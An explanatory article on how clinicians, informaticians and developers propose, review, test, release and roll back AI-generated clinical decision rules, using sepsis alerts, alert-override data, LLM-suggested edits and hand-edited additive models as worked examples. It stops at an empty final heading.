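# Safe editing of AI-generated clinical rules by clinicians and developers

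## Clinical decision rules and the people who change them

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings, recommendations or risk estimates about a particular patient. A familiar example is the message that appears when a doctor prescribes penicillin to someone with a recorded penicillin allergy. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces these systems back to the 1970s and reports that early ones were time-consuming to use and often stayed inside universities. Most now run within the electronic health record, the system in which hospital staff write notes, order drugs and read results.

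A clinical decision rule pairs an explicit condition on patient data with the output that follows when the condition holds. People wrote these rules for decades, but machine-learning systems and language models now propose some of them, as well as changes to rules already in use. Here, "AI-generated rule" means either kind of proposal. Clinicians and developers decide together whether a proposal is sound, because the decision requires knowledge of both the medicine and the software, and they usually have to adjust it. An edit is any change to a rule's conditions, threshold, inputs, output or audience, even if it changes only one number.

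### A sepsis warning, taken apart

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that results from the body's own disordered response to an infection, according to *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*. Antibiotics and fluids do more good the earlier they start, so hospitals want to find these patients early. Suppose a hypothetical hospital uses this rule:

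> IF an adult is in the hospital, AND the patient's sepsis risk score is 25 or higher, AND nobody has ordered an antibiotic in the past 24 hours, THEN show the patient's nurse a warning to check for sepsis and call a doctor.

The sepsis rule's inputs are the patient's age, the risk score and the list of drug orders. The threshold, the value at which the rule fires, is 25 on a score from 0 to 100. The output is the warning, and the audience is the nurse. The rule also needs an event that makes the software check the condition, which is easy to overlook. The informatician Adam Wright and colleagues call this event the trigger in their taxonomy of rules, published in *Beyond the threshold*. For the sepsis rule, the trigger might be the arrival of a new score every fifteen minutes.

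Two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health introduced a similar rule in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar et al., 2024) describes a warning based on COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. The warning fires when a nurse has an adult patient's chart open and the patient's score is above the threshold, unless the patient has died, gone home, moved to comfort care, left the emergency nurses' care, or already had the standard bundle of sepsis treatment. The nurse then picks an answer. "No infection suspected" silences the warning for 8 hours, while answering that treatment is in progress or that the nurse will notify the doctor immediately silences it for 12. People chose all of these conditions and silencing periods and can edit them.

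The warning seems to have helped. In the five months after launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model projected from earlier months. But the improvement was significant at only one of the two hospitals, and Boussina and colleagues had no randomised comparison group.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a widely used score, version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Epic is a company that sells electronic health records. The hospitals were shadow running the model, which means that it scored live patients but no clinician saw the output. With a threshold of 25, the stays divide as follows (the split among patients without sepsis comes from the published specificity):

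| | Alert | No alert in time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis | 650 | 399 | 1,049 |
| No sepsis | 3,832 | 27,070 | 30,902 |
| Total | 4,482 | 27,469 | 31,951 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the rule flags, here 650 of 1,049 (62%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 27,070 of 30,902 (87.6%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 650 of 4,482 (14.5%), or about six false alerts for every true one.

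Even with a specificity of 87.6%, false alerts far outnumber correct ones because sepsis is rare. It occurred in 3.3% of the stays, while 12.4% of the stays without sepsis triggered a false alert. Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alerts.

These measures also depend on what counts as one prediction, which in the table is a whole stay. When Tuttle and colleagues instead judged the score hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse would experience, positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. They also report the area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that a patient who will develop sepsis scores higher than one who won't (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). It was 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by hour. Muting the alert for eight hours after each firing lowered it to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced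 later, useful ones. Even a seemingly minor change for the convenience of busy staff, such as adding a mute period, is therefore an edit to the rule.

Whether clinicians act on an alert is a separate question from whether the alert is right. Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it or carry on without acting on it. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) define the override rate as the share of alerts seen by users that the users did not accept or acknowledge. They surveyed about 1,500 different interrupting alerts at Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, over the first half of 2023. Eleven of these alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the rest about 75%.

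A high override rate shows that something is wrong, but not what. The alert with the most overrides at Mayo told doctors that nobody had verified a new patient's home medications. Doctors could reasonably ignore it because it fired if they opened the verification task before the pharmacist had finished it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 firings of a blood-pressure warning for patients with kidney disease. The reason they selected most often was a sensible one, that they would measure the blood pressure again.

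Alert fatigue is the harmful case. Sutton and colleagues describe it as what happens when clinicians meet so many insignificant alerts that they begin to dismiss all of them, whatever their importance. Overriding can become automatic, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, and then the true alerts go past with the false ones. (The beeping of a heart monitor is a different problem. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, keep device alarms apart from decision-support alerts because their causes and remedies differ.)

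### Rules, scores and instructions

The sepsis rule mixes two kinds of material. Anyone who knows the vocabulary can see what its "if, then" frame does and argue with it. Rules like this can work very well in narrow areas. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, put decision trees for some common conditions into its record system in 2019 and 2020. Together with other quality work, the trees raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year.

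A rule that is easy to read can still depend on details the reader doesn't see. To apply "No antibiotic ordered", for example, the software needs a list of which drugs count, and by which routes into the body. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine cases in which such lists went wrong. A common cause was a list that included routes by which a drug never reaches the whole body. Some faults produced false alerts and others suppressed alerts that should have fired. In the hypothetical rule, an order for antibiotic eye drops could switch off the sepsis warning.

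The risk score is harder to inspect. The Epic model, which 731 hospitals were using as of August 2025, combines 66 features of the patient's record through a large set of small decision trees, and nobody can check it by reading it. People can retrain it, which changes how it weighs the features, or they can change the threshold applied to its score. Changing the threshold is easier, but the same threshold can catch a different share of sepsis cases at each hospital. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. Each system had tuned the model to its own past patients, which may explain part of the spread. A threshold of 25 would therefore miss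 more than 40% of cases at Michigan and fewer than 40% at Emory.

Language models add written instructions as a third kind of material. Penda's newer tool, AI Consult, sends a visit's notes and a prompt to a general-purpose language model, which returns green, yellow or red. If the result is red, the clinician must read the advice before going on. The prompt contains local context, a summary of guidelines and worked examples of each colour. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes setting the alert threshold as "primarily a prompt engineering problem". There is no numeric setting to adjust, so the team added examples to the prompt to make missing vital signs trigger a red. Early versions also returned red for gaps in the patient's history, but the team relaxed that standard because Penda's clinicians could not have met it without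 overhauling how they took notes. Penda can also switch to a different language model, which can change the colours even if the prompt stays the same.

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, extended COMPOSER with two thresholds on a score from 0 to 1. The alert fires if the score is above 0.75. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. The alert then fires only if severe sepsis ranks among the five most likely diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. On 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024, the extended system had a positive predictive value of 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and both had a sensitivity of 70.8%. Anyone editing the extended system has to keep two thresholds,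 a set of prompts and an "if, then" condition consistent with one another.

### Who knows what

An alert at Mayo Clinic shows why this work takes several kinds of people. The alert told staff when a patient with an infection lacked the right isolation precautions. In April 2023, overrides of the alert rose sharply, mostly at one site. A technical group reviewed how the alert was built and found no logical error or recent change. A second group, made up of clinical staff from the site and operational managers, found several causes, including that Mayo had stopped requiring masks for everyone at about that time.

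Bedside clinicians, the nurses, doctors and pharmacists who receive the alerts, know when advice is useful and when it comes too late. Penda first planned to run AI Consult as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but testing showed that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward taking it back. In San Diego, the team sent the sepsis warning to nurses because an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and may not open the right chart in time. Bedside clinicians tend to miss alerts that should have fired but didn't, since nothing appears on the screen.

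Builders are the people with permission to create or change rules in the hospital's record system. They know which field holds which fact and when the software checks it. A builder without clinical training can miss something like the eye-drop problem, and so can clinicians, because they never see the list. Clinical informaticians, who are mostly doctors, nurses and pharmacists specialising in these systems, translate between builders and clinicians. Some treat patients only part time or not at all, so their knowledge of the ward can become outdated.

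Data scientists train the risk scores and measure their accuracy. They more often overlook what happens after the model produces a score: who sees it, how often, and how a mute period affects it.

The vendor of the record system knows its own code and sees many hospitals, but knows less about any one of them. For *Multiple perspectives on clinical decision support*, Ash, Sittig and colleagues (2015) interviewed 191 people at ten healthcare organisations and five vendors between 2007 and 2011. Hospital staff often complained that vendor employees did not understand healthcare well enough. Companies that sell ready-made rules underestimated the work of fitting them to a hospital, and hospitals underestimated the work of writing them. Each group believed that the others did not understand its work. Products have changed considerably since then, but the division of labour that produced those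 complaints remains.

A governance committee sits above them all. The organisations in *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management* all had committees of mixed professions that made the final decisions, and the more experienced organisations had several layers of committees. A committee knows the hospital's priorities and legal duties, but it can't know every rule. Mayo's expert panel has more than thirty members, yet they were unfamiliar with the isolation alert when its overrides rose sharply.

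### The path of an edit

Suppose a language model, given a batch of sepsis cases that a rule missed, proposes that the rule ignore antibiotics that only reach the skin or the eye. During revision, a pharmacist might point out that some antibiotics, such as vancomycin, barely leave the gut when swallowed, and a developer might find that the record system stores the route of administration in two different fields.

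The revised edit then goes to an approver, a named person or committee who must agree to it before release. The team can test an edit in several ways. In a replay, they run the old and new versions on past patients and check which patients' outputs change. Regression cases are stored patients with a known correct output, which the team re-runs after every edit. In shadow running, the team runs the new version on live patients without showing anyone the result. At release, the new version starts to reach nurses, who should be told about the change. A silent edit is a change in behaviour that reaches patients without review, or without notice to the people relying on the rule.

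Monitoring begins immediately. The simplest measure is the firing rate, which is how often the rule triggers in a given period. The San Diego team also checked sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks, and kept a dashboard that showed whether the model's inputs had drifted out of their usual range.

Real projects return to earlier steps. Doctors in San Diego reviewed COMPOSER's output during shadow running, and the team adjusted the algorithm repeatedly before launch. The team planned to retrain the model if its performance fell after launch, but had not needed to by the time they published. Retraining takes time, and a hospital with a misfiring alert may not want to wait. Rollback is faster. A builder restores the previous approved version, using a change record that lists what the edit altered, who made it, why, on what evidence and with whose approval. The nurses get the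 old warning back, still with its eye-drop fault, while the team works out what went wrong with the new one.

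## How AI proposes rules and how clinicians judge the proposals

The eye-drop proposal was hypothetical, but researchers have tried several ways of generating real ones. A program can search patient records for conditions associated with a bad outcome, or search past alerts for situations in which clinicians nearly always dismissed them. A language model can also write a rule from the medical information in its training text. These methods fail in different ways, so a reviewer needs to know which method produced a proposal.

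### Rules from patient records

A program that searches patient records can find real patterns that reflect how a hospital treats patients rather than how ill they are. In a well-known case, a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals treated the asthma patients faster and more aggressively, so a rule that sent them home early would have killed some of them.

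In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues looked for a way to find such rules before anyone uses them. They took records of 24,508 intensive care patients treated at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008, and used 17 facts about each patient, such as age, heart rate and blood test results, to predict who died in hospital. Their program built many small decision trees and turned the paths through them into about 2,000 rules. A typical rule might pick out patients over 75 with very low blood pressure and a poor coma score. The program then fitted a model that gives each rule a weight and pushes most weights to zero, which left 126 rules.

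A doctor can read 126 rules but could not check 24,508 patients by hand. Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco each reviewed the rules on a website, taking about 41 minutes on average. For every rule, the site showed typical values for the patients who met it next to those for all patients. Without being told how many of these patients had died, the clinicians estimated on a five-point scale how much meeting the rule would lower or raise the risk of death.

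Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules from least to most dangerous, once by the clinicians' average answer and once by the observed death rate. They measured disagreement over a rule as the difference between its two ranks. The two rankings generally agreed. The largest overestimate of danger was 49 places, for a rule ranked 30th by death rate and 79th by the clinicians' answers. The team then examined the twelve rules with the largest gaps, six whose danger the clinicians had overestimated and six whose danger they had underestimated.

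One of the twelve rules covered patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. The clinicians thought these patients were in great danger, yet relatively few of them had died. The cause was a miscoded variable. Staff could not assess the responsiveness of patients with a breathing tube, and the database gave all of those patients the lowest possible score, as if they were in a deep coma. A later release of the database let the team separate the groups. The death rate was 28% among patients who scored below 8 and had no tube, and 19% among patients with a tube, who were about five times as numerous. Combining the two groups made a very low score look much less dangerous than it is.

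The breathing tube was also a hidden confounder, a factor missing from the data that distorted the link between the oxygen ratio and death. This ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe, and a high ratio is healthy. More than half of the patients had no recorded ratio, so the program used the average, 332.6, for all of them. About 6% of these patients had a tube, compared with 60% of patients with a measured ratio. A rule for ratios just above the average therefore picked out mostly patients with tubes. Among patients with a ratio above about 337, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without.

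The clinicians had rated a high oxygen ratio as reassuring, which was physiologically correct, but the model used the ratio largely as a proxy for whether a patient had a breathing tube. The ratio was the most important variable both in a model trained on the deaths and in one trained on the clinicians' answers, so a reviewer who checked only which variables mattered would have seen no disagreement.

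A large gap doesn't show who is wrong, though. Only three of the twelve rules led to these data problems. In the other nine, Gennatas and colleagues concluded that the clinicians had misjudged the risk. For example, the clinicians overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise fairly stable, and underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin in the blood. (Three of the nine also included patients with the lowest coma scores, so the miscoding may explain part of those gaps too.)

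Dropping every disputed rule would therefore discard good rules along with bad ones. It is also cruder than redrawing a model's risk curves by hand, which some models allow. The team tested removing rules, starting with the most disputed. Predictions got worse on patients from the same database. They improved on a recoded version of the database and on patients from the following four years, but accuracy fell again when only the 53 least disputed rules remained. Without the most disputed rules, the model also reached its best accuracy with about 400 training patients instead of about 800.

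The result on the original database is the most worrying for developers, because testing a model on held-back patients from the same source is standard practice, and here the model did better on that test with the faulty rules left in. Those rules reduced accuracy only once the data changed. However, all of the patients came from one hospital, and the team had no independent set of patients for choosing how many rules to drop.

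### Rules from dismissed alerts

Hospitals that run alerts also have a log of what clinicians did with each one. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, trained a model on such data to predict whether a clinician would accept an alert. The data covered almost three million firings of 139 alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville in 2019 and 2020. Clinicians had accepted the alert in 12.3% of these firings. The model based its predictions on 2,689 facts about the patient, the user and the setting.

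The model was too complicated to read, so the team used explainable-AI methods to extract simple statements that approximate its behavior. One such statement might be that clinicians rarely accept a breast cancer screening alert for a patient in hospice care. The matching edit would stop showing the alert for these patients.

Each suggestion had to pass seven statistical filters. One required that clinicians had dismissed more than 98% of the firings that the edit would remove. Another accounted for small samples by requiring a probability above 50% that the true acceptance rate was no higher than 2%. For example, if the screening alert fired 1,000 times for hospice patients and clinicians accepted it 16 times, the observed acceptance rate would be 1.6%, and the team's formula would give a 78% probability that the true rate is no higher than 2%. The same observed rate from fewer firings would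 give a lower probability. After filtering, 1,727 suggestions remained.

The team first compared these suggestions with the hospital's log of changes to its alerts. Seventy-six fully or partly matched a change the hospital had already made. One would have switched off a warning about certain painkillers in pregnancy on the ward for women who had just given birth, which the hospital had done in August 2020. In interviews, clinicians and other staff judged another 20 suggestions to be correct. Together, the 96 suggestions would have removed 278,807 alert firings, or 9.3% of the total.

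The 96 suggestions concern only 18 of the 139 alerts, and two of those alerts account for most of the 9.3% reduction in firings (92% of the firings removed). One is for confirming that a patient in transit has reached the bed, and the other is about unfinished decisions on home medications. Most of the suggestions repeated fixes that Vanderbilt had found on its own. Liu and colleagues argue that a hospital with fewer people to review alerts would gain more. That is plausible, since Vanderbilt had worked with 28 clinicians on its alerts in 2020 alone, but the study covered only Vanderbilt. It also used only past data, so it could not show whether the changes would have helped or harmed patients.

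The rejected suggestions show that this method fails when staff ignore a correct alert, because it treats dismissed alerts as useless. An accurate log can therefore lead to a dangerous suggestion. One such suggestion was to stop showing an urgent alert about suicidal patients to staff from a particular behavioural health department, who rarely accepted it. Clinicians refused because the department a doctor logs in from has no bearing on whether a patient needs a safety assessment. If anything, the pattern suggested that the staff needed retraining. Another such suggestion would have switched off a reminder to record children's weights for nurses based at one adult hospital. The reviewer again recommended training.

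The comments clinicians write when they dismiss an alert can help separate these cases, but clinicians at Vanderbilt wrote 85,886 of them in a year. In *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), two physicians and GPT-4, a language model from 2023, each summarised 3,919 comments about eight alerts. Five experts rated the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They rated GPT-4's more complete (3.4 against 2.7 on a five-point scale) and equally accurate (4.5 for both). According to the abstract, GPT-4's summaries were also significantly more useful, but the scores were 4.0 and 3.9, and the difference was not significant by the study's own cut-off. A reviewer can use such a summary, though it isn't a proposed rule, to learn whether people dismissed a flu vaccine reminder because the patient had refused or because the flu season was over, and those reasons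 call for different edits.

### Asking a language model for improvements

The Vanderbilt group had also asked ChatGPT directly whether to add exclusions to seven alerts (Liu, Wright and colleagues, 2023, *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*). The team described each alert and listed the conditions under which it fired. ChatGPT produced 36 suggestions, and clinical informaticians had already written 29 for the same alerts during an earlier clean-up. Four physicians and a pharmacist, all experienced in improving alerts, rated the 65 suggestions from 1 to 5. They knew the list combined human and AI suggestions but not which ones came from ChatGPT.

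ChatGPT wrote nine of the 20 top-rated suggestions, but the informaticians' suggestions were rated more useful on average (3.5, against 2.7 for ChatGPT's). Reviewers also rated whether they could accept each suggestion without edits. The informaticians' suggestions averaged 2.8 and ChatGPT's averaged 1.8, so suggestions from both sources usually needed editing.

These scores are out of date because ChatGPT was running on GPT-3.5, a 2022 model that much more capable models have since replaced. How the reviewers handled a flawed suggestion is still informative.

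### Programs that a language model writes and revises

Newer systems let the language model write the whole rule and then improve it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, describe one that works as follows:

1. A statistics program summarises each variable in the training data and measures how closely it goes with the outcome.
2. A language model, which at this stage sees only the names of the variables and a description of the task, writes down what medicine would predict for each variable. It suggests a threshold and states how confident it is.
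3. The language model combines both sets of notes into version 0 of the rule, a short Python program with a comment explaining each branch.
4. The software runs the program on the training patients. It sends the language model a sample of the errors, plus a sample of patients whom the previous version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The language model returns a small edit, such as a change to one or two thresholds.
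5. After a fixed number of rounds, the software selects the version that did best on a separate set of patients.

The software keeps every version that runs, including those that do worse than the one before. Once the software has selected a version, the program makes its predictions without the language model.

In one example, the system learned from 3,000 patients in a critical care database. Version 0 flagged almost every patient, with a sensitivity of about 0.95 and a specificity of about 0.15, so it raised a false alarm for about 85% of patients without the outcome. The first few revisions mainly cut the false alarms, later ones made finer adjustments, and the software selected version 9. Over three runs with the same amount of data, the selected programs averaged a sensitivity of 0.785 and a specificity of 0.625.

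Those figures come from test sets in which half of the patients had the outcome. In such a group, about 68% of the program's flags would be correct. If only one patient in ten had the outcome, about 19% of the flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

The method compares best with conventional ones when data are scarce. With ten training patients from the critical care database, its programs classified 64% of the test patients correctly, while the ten conventional methods reached at most about 58%. With 3,000 training patients, the programs reached about 71%, but several conventional methods reached 75% or more. On a second task, predicting depression from blood measurements, the programs were only 56% accurate with 3,000 training patients, compared with 50% for guessing.

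The choice of language model also affected the balance between missed cases and false alarms. On the depression task, programs written by GPT-5.5 had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.19, while programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro had a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.50. Switching from GPT-5.5 to Gemini therefore meant more missed cases and fewer false alarms, much as moving a threshold would. A hospital that switched models could easily make such a change without intending it or noticing.

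No step in the loop that Xu and colleagues describe involves a clinician, although one of them works in a hospital's critical care department. A researcher writes the task description and decides which accuracy measures take priority. The "medical knowledge" in step 2 comes from the language model itself. The automatic checks confirm that the program loads and has the right form, but they don't test its medical reasoning.

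Xu and colleagues argue that the loop itself protects against invented medical claims, because an implausible threshold will usually cause errors that the next revision can correct. The loop can correct a rule that conflicts with the data, but not one that reproduces a mistake in the data. A rule that treated the lowest coma scores as only moderately dangerous would have done well on the Boston patients, and the loop would have kept it. Xu and colleagues also filled in missing values with the average, the same step that made the oxygen ratio a proxy for whether a patient had a breathing tube. A clinician could spot such a fault in a readable program, but only if clinician review is part of the process.

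### Who should carry out the rule

A hospital can run a rule as ordinary code, or it can give the rule's text to a language model to follow, as Penda's AI Consult does with its guideline summaries. In October 2026, Lu, Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on lung cancer guidelines in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*. Each method had to decide which of nine treatment situations a patient was in, such as "advanced cancer with a treatable mutation, first treatment". Both received the same facts about each patient, including the correct cancer stage.

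The code chose the reference situation in 79.9% of cases. The language model chose it in 38.3% when given only the list of situations, and in 59.5% when also given the guideline's entry conditions word for word. Telling it to reason step by step didn't help (58.3%), and adding nine worked examples lowered the figure to 35.4%. Most errors were mix-ups between similar situations. When Lu and colleagues merged similar situations into broader groups, the model with step-by-step reasoning did as well as the code, at 94.2%.

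Lu and colleagues tested only small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the strongest models available in late 2026. They did use stronger models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to draft the code for the rules, then tested and corrected it themselves without an independent clinical check. They took the reference answers from keywords in the treating clinicians' plans, which is a rough standard.

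Still, the study gives some support to having a strong model draft a rule and ordinary code carry it out. The code always gives the same output for the same inputs, so a team can see exactly what an edit changes. But that output depends on the facts the code receives. In a related test, its output matched the clinicians' plans in 67.0% of cases when the patient's details came in fixed fields and a calculator worked out the cancer stage, but in only 24.7% when a language model supplied a free-text profile and its own estimate of the stage.

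### Does expert review catch bad proposals?

All of these methods produce some bad proposals, and hospitals rely on experts to stop them. Experts could still let bad proposals through because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves, or rubber-stamping, which is approving proposals without properly examining them. None of the studies above measured either one, so we can't tell from them how often a clinician would approve a bad AI-generated rule. To measure this, a study would need to give reviewers proposals with known faults, tell only some of the reviewers that a machine wrote them, and count the approvals in each group.

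There is some indirect evidence, and part of it is uncomfortable. One of the seven alerts in the ChatGPT study warns doctors who order a live vaccine for a patient with a weakened immune system. These are the average ratings for three suggestions about that alert and, for comparison, the top-rated suggestion in the study, which concerned an alert about nausea after surgery:

| Suggestion | Written by | Useful | Acceptable without edits |
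| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nausea alert: include fellows among the roles | Human | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Vaccine alert: add active chemotherapy as a criterion | Human | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Vaccine alert: exclude patients on chemotherapy or radiation | ChatGPT | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Vaccine alert: add adalimumab, "etanerfigut" and golimumab | ChatGPT | 4.4 | 2.2 |

ChatGPT's suggestion included etanerfigut, a drug that does not exist. It presumably meant etanercept. The reviewers were reluctant to accept the suggestion as written, but they were almost as reluctant to accept the sound human suggestion to add chemotherapy, so a builder could not have told from these scores that one of the listed drugs was not real.

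The chemotherapy suggestions are more worrying. The human suggestion would make the alert fire for patients on chemotherapy. ChatGPT's suggestion, read literally, would turn the alert off for these patients, who are among those it is meant to protect. Reviewers gave the two suggestions nearly the same scores. The usefulness question asked only whether a suggestion contained useful concepts, and chemotherapy is clearly relevant here. A separate question asked whether a suggestion was the wrong way round, and on average the reviewers disagreed that ChatGPT's suggestions were. They may have read "exclude" in the chemotherapy suggestion as "don't vaccinate", but a developer who read it as "don't alert" would have built a dangerous rule from a highly rated suggestion.

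The interviews in the alert-log study are more encouraging. Clinicians rejected the machine's suggestions about suicide risk and children's weights, for good reasons. Each suggestion named the staff who would stop seeing the alert, which made its consequence concrete. Asking "who will no longer get this alert?" would probably have exposed the chemotherapy exclusion too.

Structured or blinded review is commonly proposed as a way to reduce automation bias. The best evidence for this comes from the intensive care rules, where the site hid the death rates until clinicians had committed to an answer. Fifteen clinicians, each working for less than an hour, gave answers that led the team to a miscoded coma score in the database. The clinicians weren't looking for the error, and the team had to investigate to diagnose it. The literature had largely ignored it, although publications had cited the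 database more than ten thousand times by the end of 2018. If the site had first shown the clinicians that patients with the lowest scores died less often than expected, some would probably have thought of an explanation and moved on.

Hiding who wrote a proposal is a weaker protection. It stops reviewers from deferring to a machine or marking its suggestions down out of suspicion, but a confident and detailed suggestion can still persuade them. An attentive reviewer could also often have guessed the source, because ChatGPT's suggestions averaged 134 characters and the human ones 58. The 76 Vanderbilt suggestions that matched earlier changes are better evidence on this point, because the people who made those changes had never seen the machine's proposals. The 20 suggestions from the interviews lack that independence.

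No study here compared blinded and open review of the same proposals, so we don't know how much blinding helps. Careful review is also slow. The San Francisco clinicians spent about 20 seconds on each rule. At that pace, one person would need more than nine hours to review Vanderbilt's 1,727 suggestions, and judging an exclusion properly takes longer than estimating a risk. Reviewers are most tempted to approve suggestions without checking them when the list is that long and most of the items look reasonable.

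A hospital could measure this problem in its own reviewers with little effort by mixing a few proposals it knows are bad, such as the suicide-alert exclusion, into each batch and counting how many are approved. If reviewers approve those as readily as the rest, their approval is very little evidence that a proposal is good.

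## How clinicians and developers edit a learned model

A team that finds a fault in a learned model can change the faulty part by hand, or it can change the instructions and have an AI agent rebuild the model. Both methods need a model that people can read. The model usually produces a risk score, which a decision rule then compares with a threshold.

### A sum of readable curves

Editing by hand works well on a generalized additive model, which has a separate curve for each input. To score a patient, the software reads one number off each curve and adds the numbers up. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the formula is:

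ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, each x is an input such as age or blood pressure, each f is the curve for that input, and β₀ is a constant that sets the starting level.

The left-hand side is the log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9 and log odds of about −2.2. Developers work in log odds because a sum of curves can be any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. A curve value of 0 leaves the patient's risk unchanged, and a positive value raises it. Adding 0.5 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65, which turns a 10% risk into 15% and a 50% risk into 62%.

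Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Curves that bend can fit the data more closely, and a doctor can still inspect and dispute each one.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The asthma case from the previous section comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

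In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues attribute this to treatment, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to seek help sooner, according to Caruana's talk *Transparent ML* (2017). The data therefore didn't record how patients would fare without that care, which is what the hospital needed to know.

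The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma effect in a neural network, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They still rejected the networks because nobody could see what else was wrong with them. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked low-risk because they had received unusually intensive care. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let them correct it by changing one weight.

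Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the same project, 10.9% of whom had died. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which is harder to read, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause for the latter two and proposed to investigate them before removing or redrawing those terms.

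### Redrawing the curves

GAM Changer is a browser tool for making such changes. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a session in which four people used it on the pneumonia model. A machine-learning researcher shared the screen with a physician and two other researchers, and made each edit after the group had discussed it.

They started with age, the most influential input. Its curve rose from −0.4 for patients in their twenties to 0.5 for those in their nineties, which gave the older group about 2.5 times the odds of death. Past 100, the predicted risk dropped to that of people some 30 years younger. The data contained few patients that old, and they may have been unusually hardy. The physician feared the drop would deprive very old people of care, so the group raised the curve past 100 to match the ages just before it.

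The curve also jumped between ages 86 and 87, where the predicted probability of death rose by 4.89%. The group selected ages 81 to 87 and used a tool that draws a straight line between the ends of the selection. The predicted risk now rises gradually, so it is no longer much lower at 86 than at 87.

Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its curve has only two values. The group set the value for asthma to zero, which removed its effect on the score. Wang and colleagues call this a conservative edit, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. They wanted further experiments before making that change.

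Three panels appear beside the curve. One recalculates the model's accuracy, AUC, and counts of right and wrong predictions after every edit, either for all patients, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a subgroup such as women. The narrower views matter because an edit that affects few patients barely changes the overall figures. The edit for people over 100 affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the session and turned two correct predictions into false alarms. This lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but two new errors among 28 patients are worth checking.

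The second panel compares the affected patients with all patients on every input and lists the biggest differences first. Sex came near the top for the over-100 edit because more women than men live past 100.

The third panel records the edit history. After each edit, the tool saves a snapshot of the whole model with the time, an identifier and a note in which the user can give the reason for the edit. Users can undo an edit or reopen any earlier version, and they must review and confirm all their edits before saving the final model.

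A second session, on a model that predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis, shows how much the choice of editing tool matters. The predicted risk rose and fell as breathing rate increased above normal, and the physician wanted it never to fall. A straight line would have achieved that, but it would also have erased a flat stretch covering many children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast but rarely need treatment for sepsis. The group instead used a tool that makes the smallest changes needed to stop a curve from falling, which kept the flat stretch.

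### Re-instructing an agent

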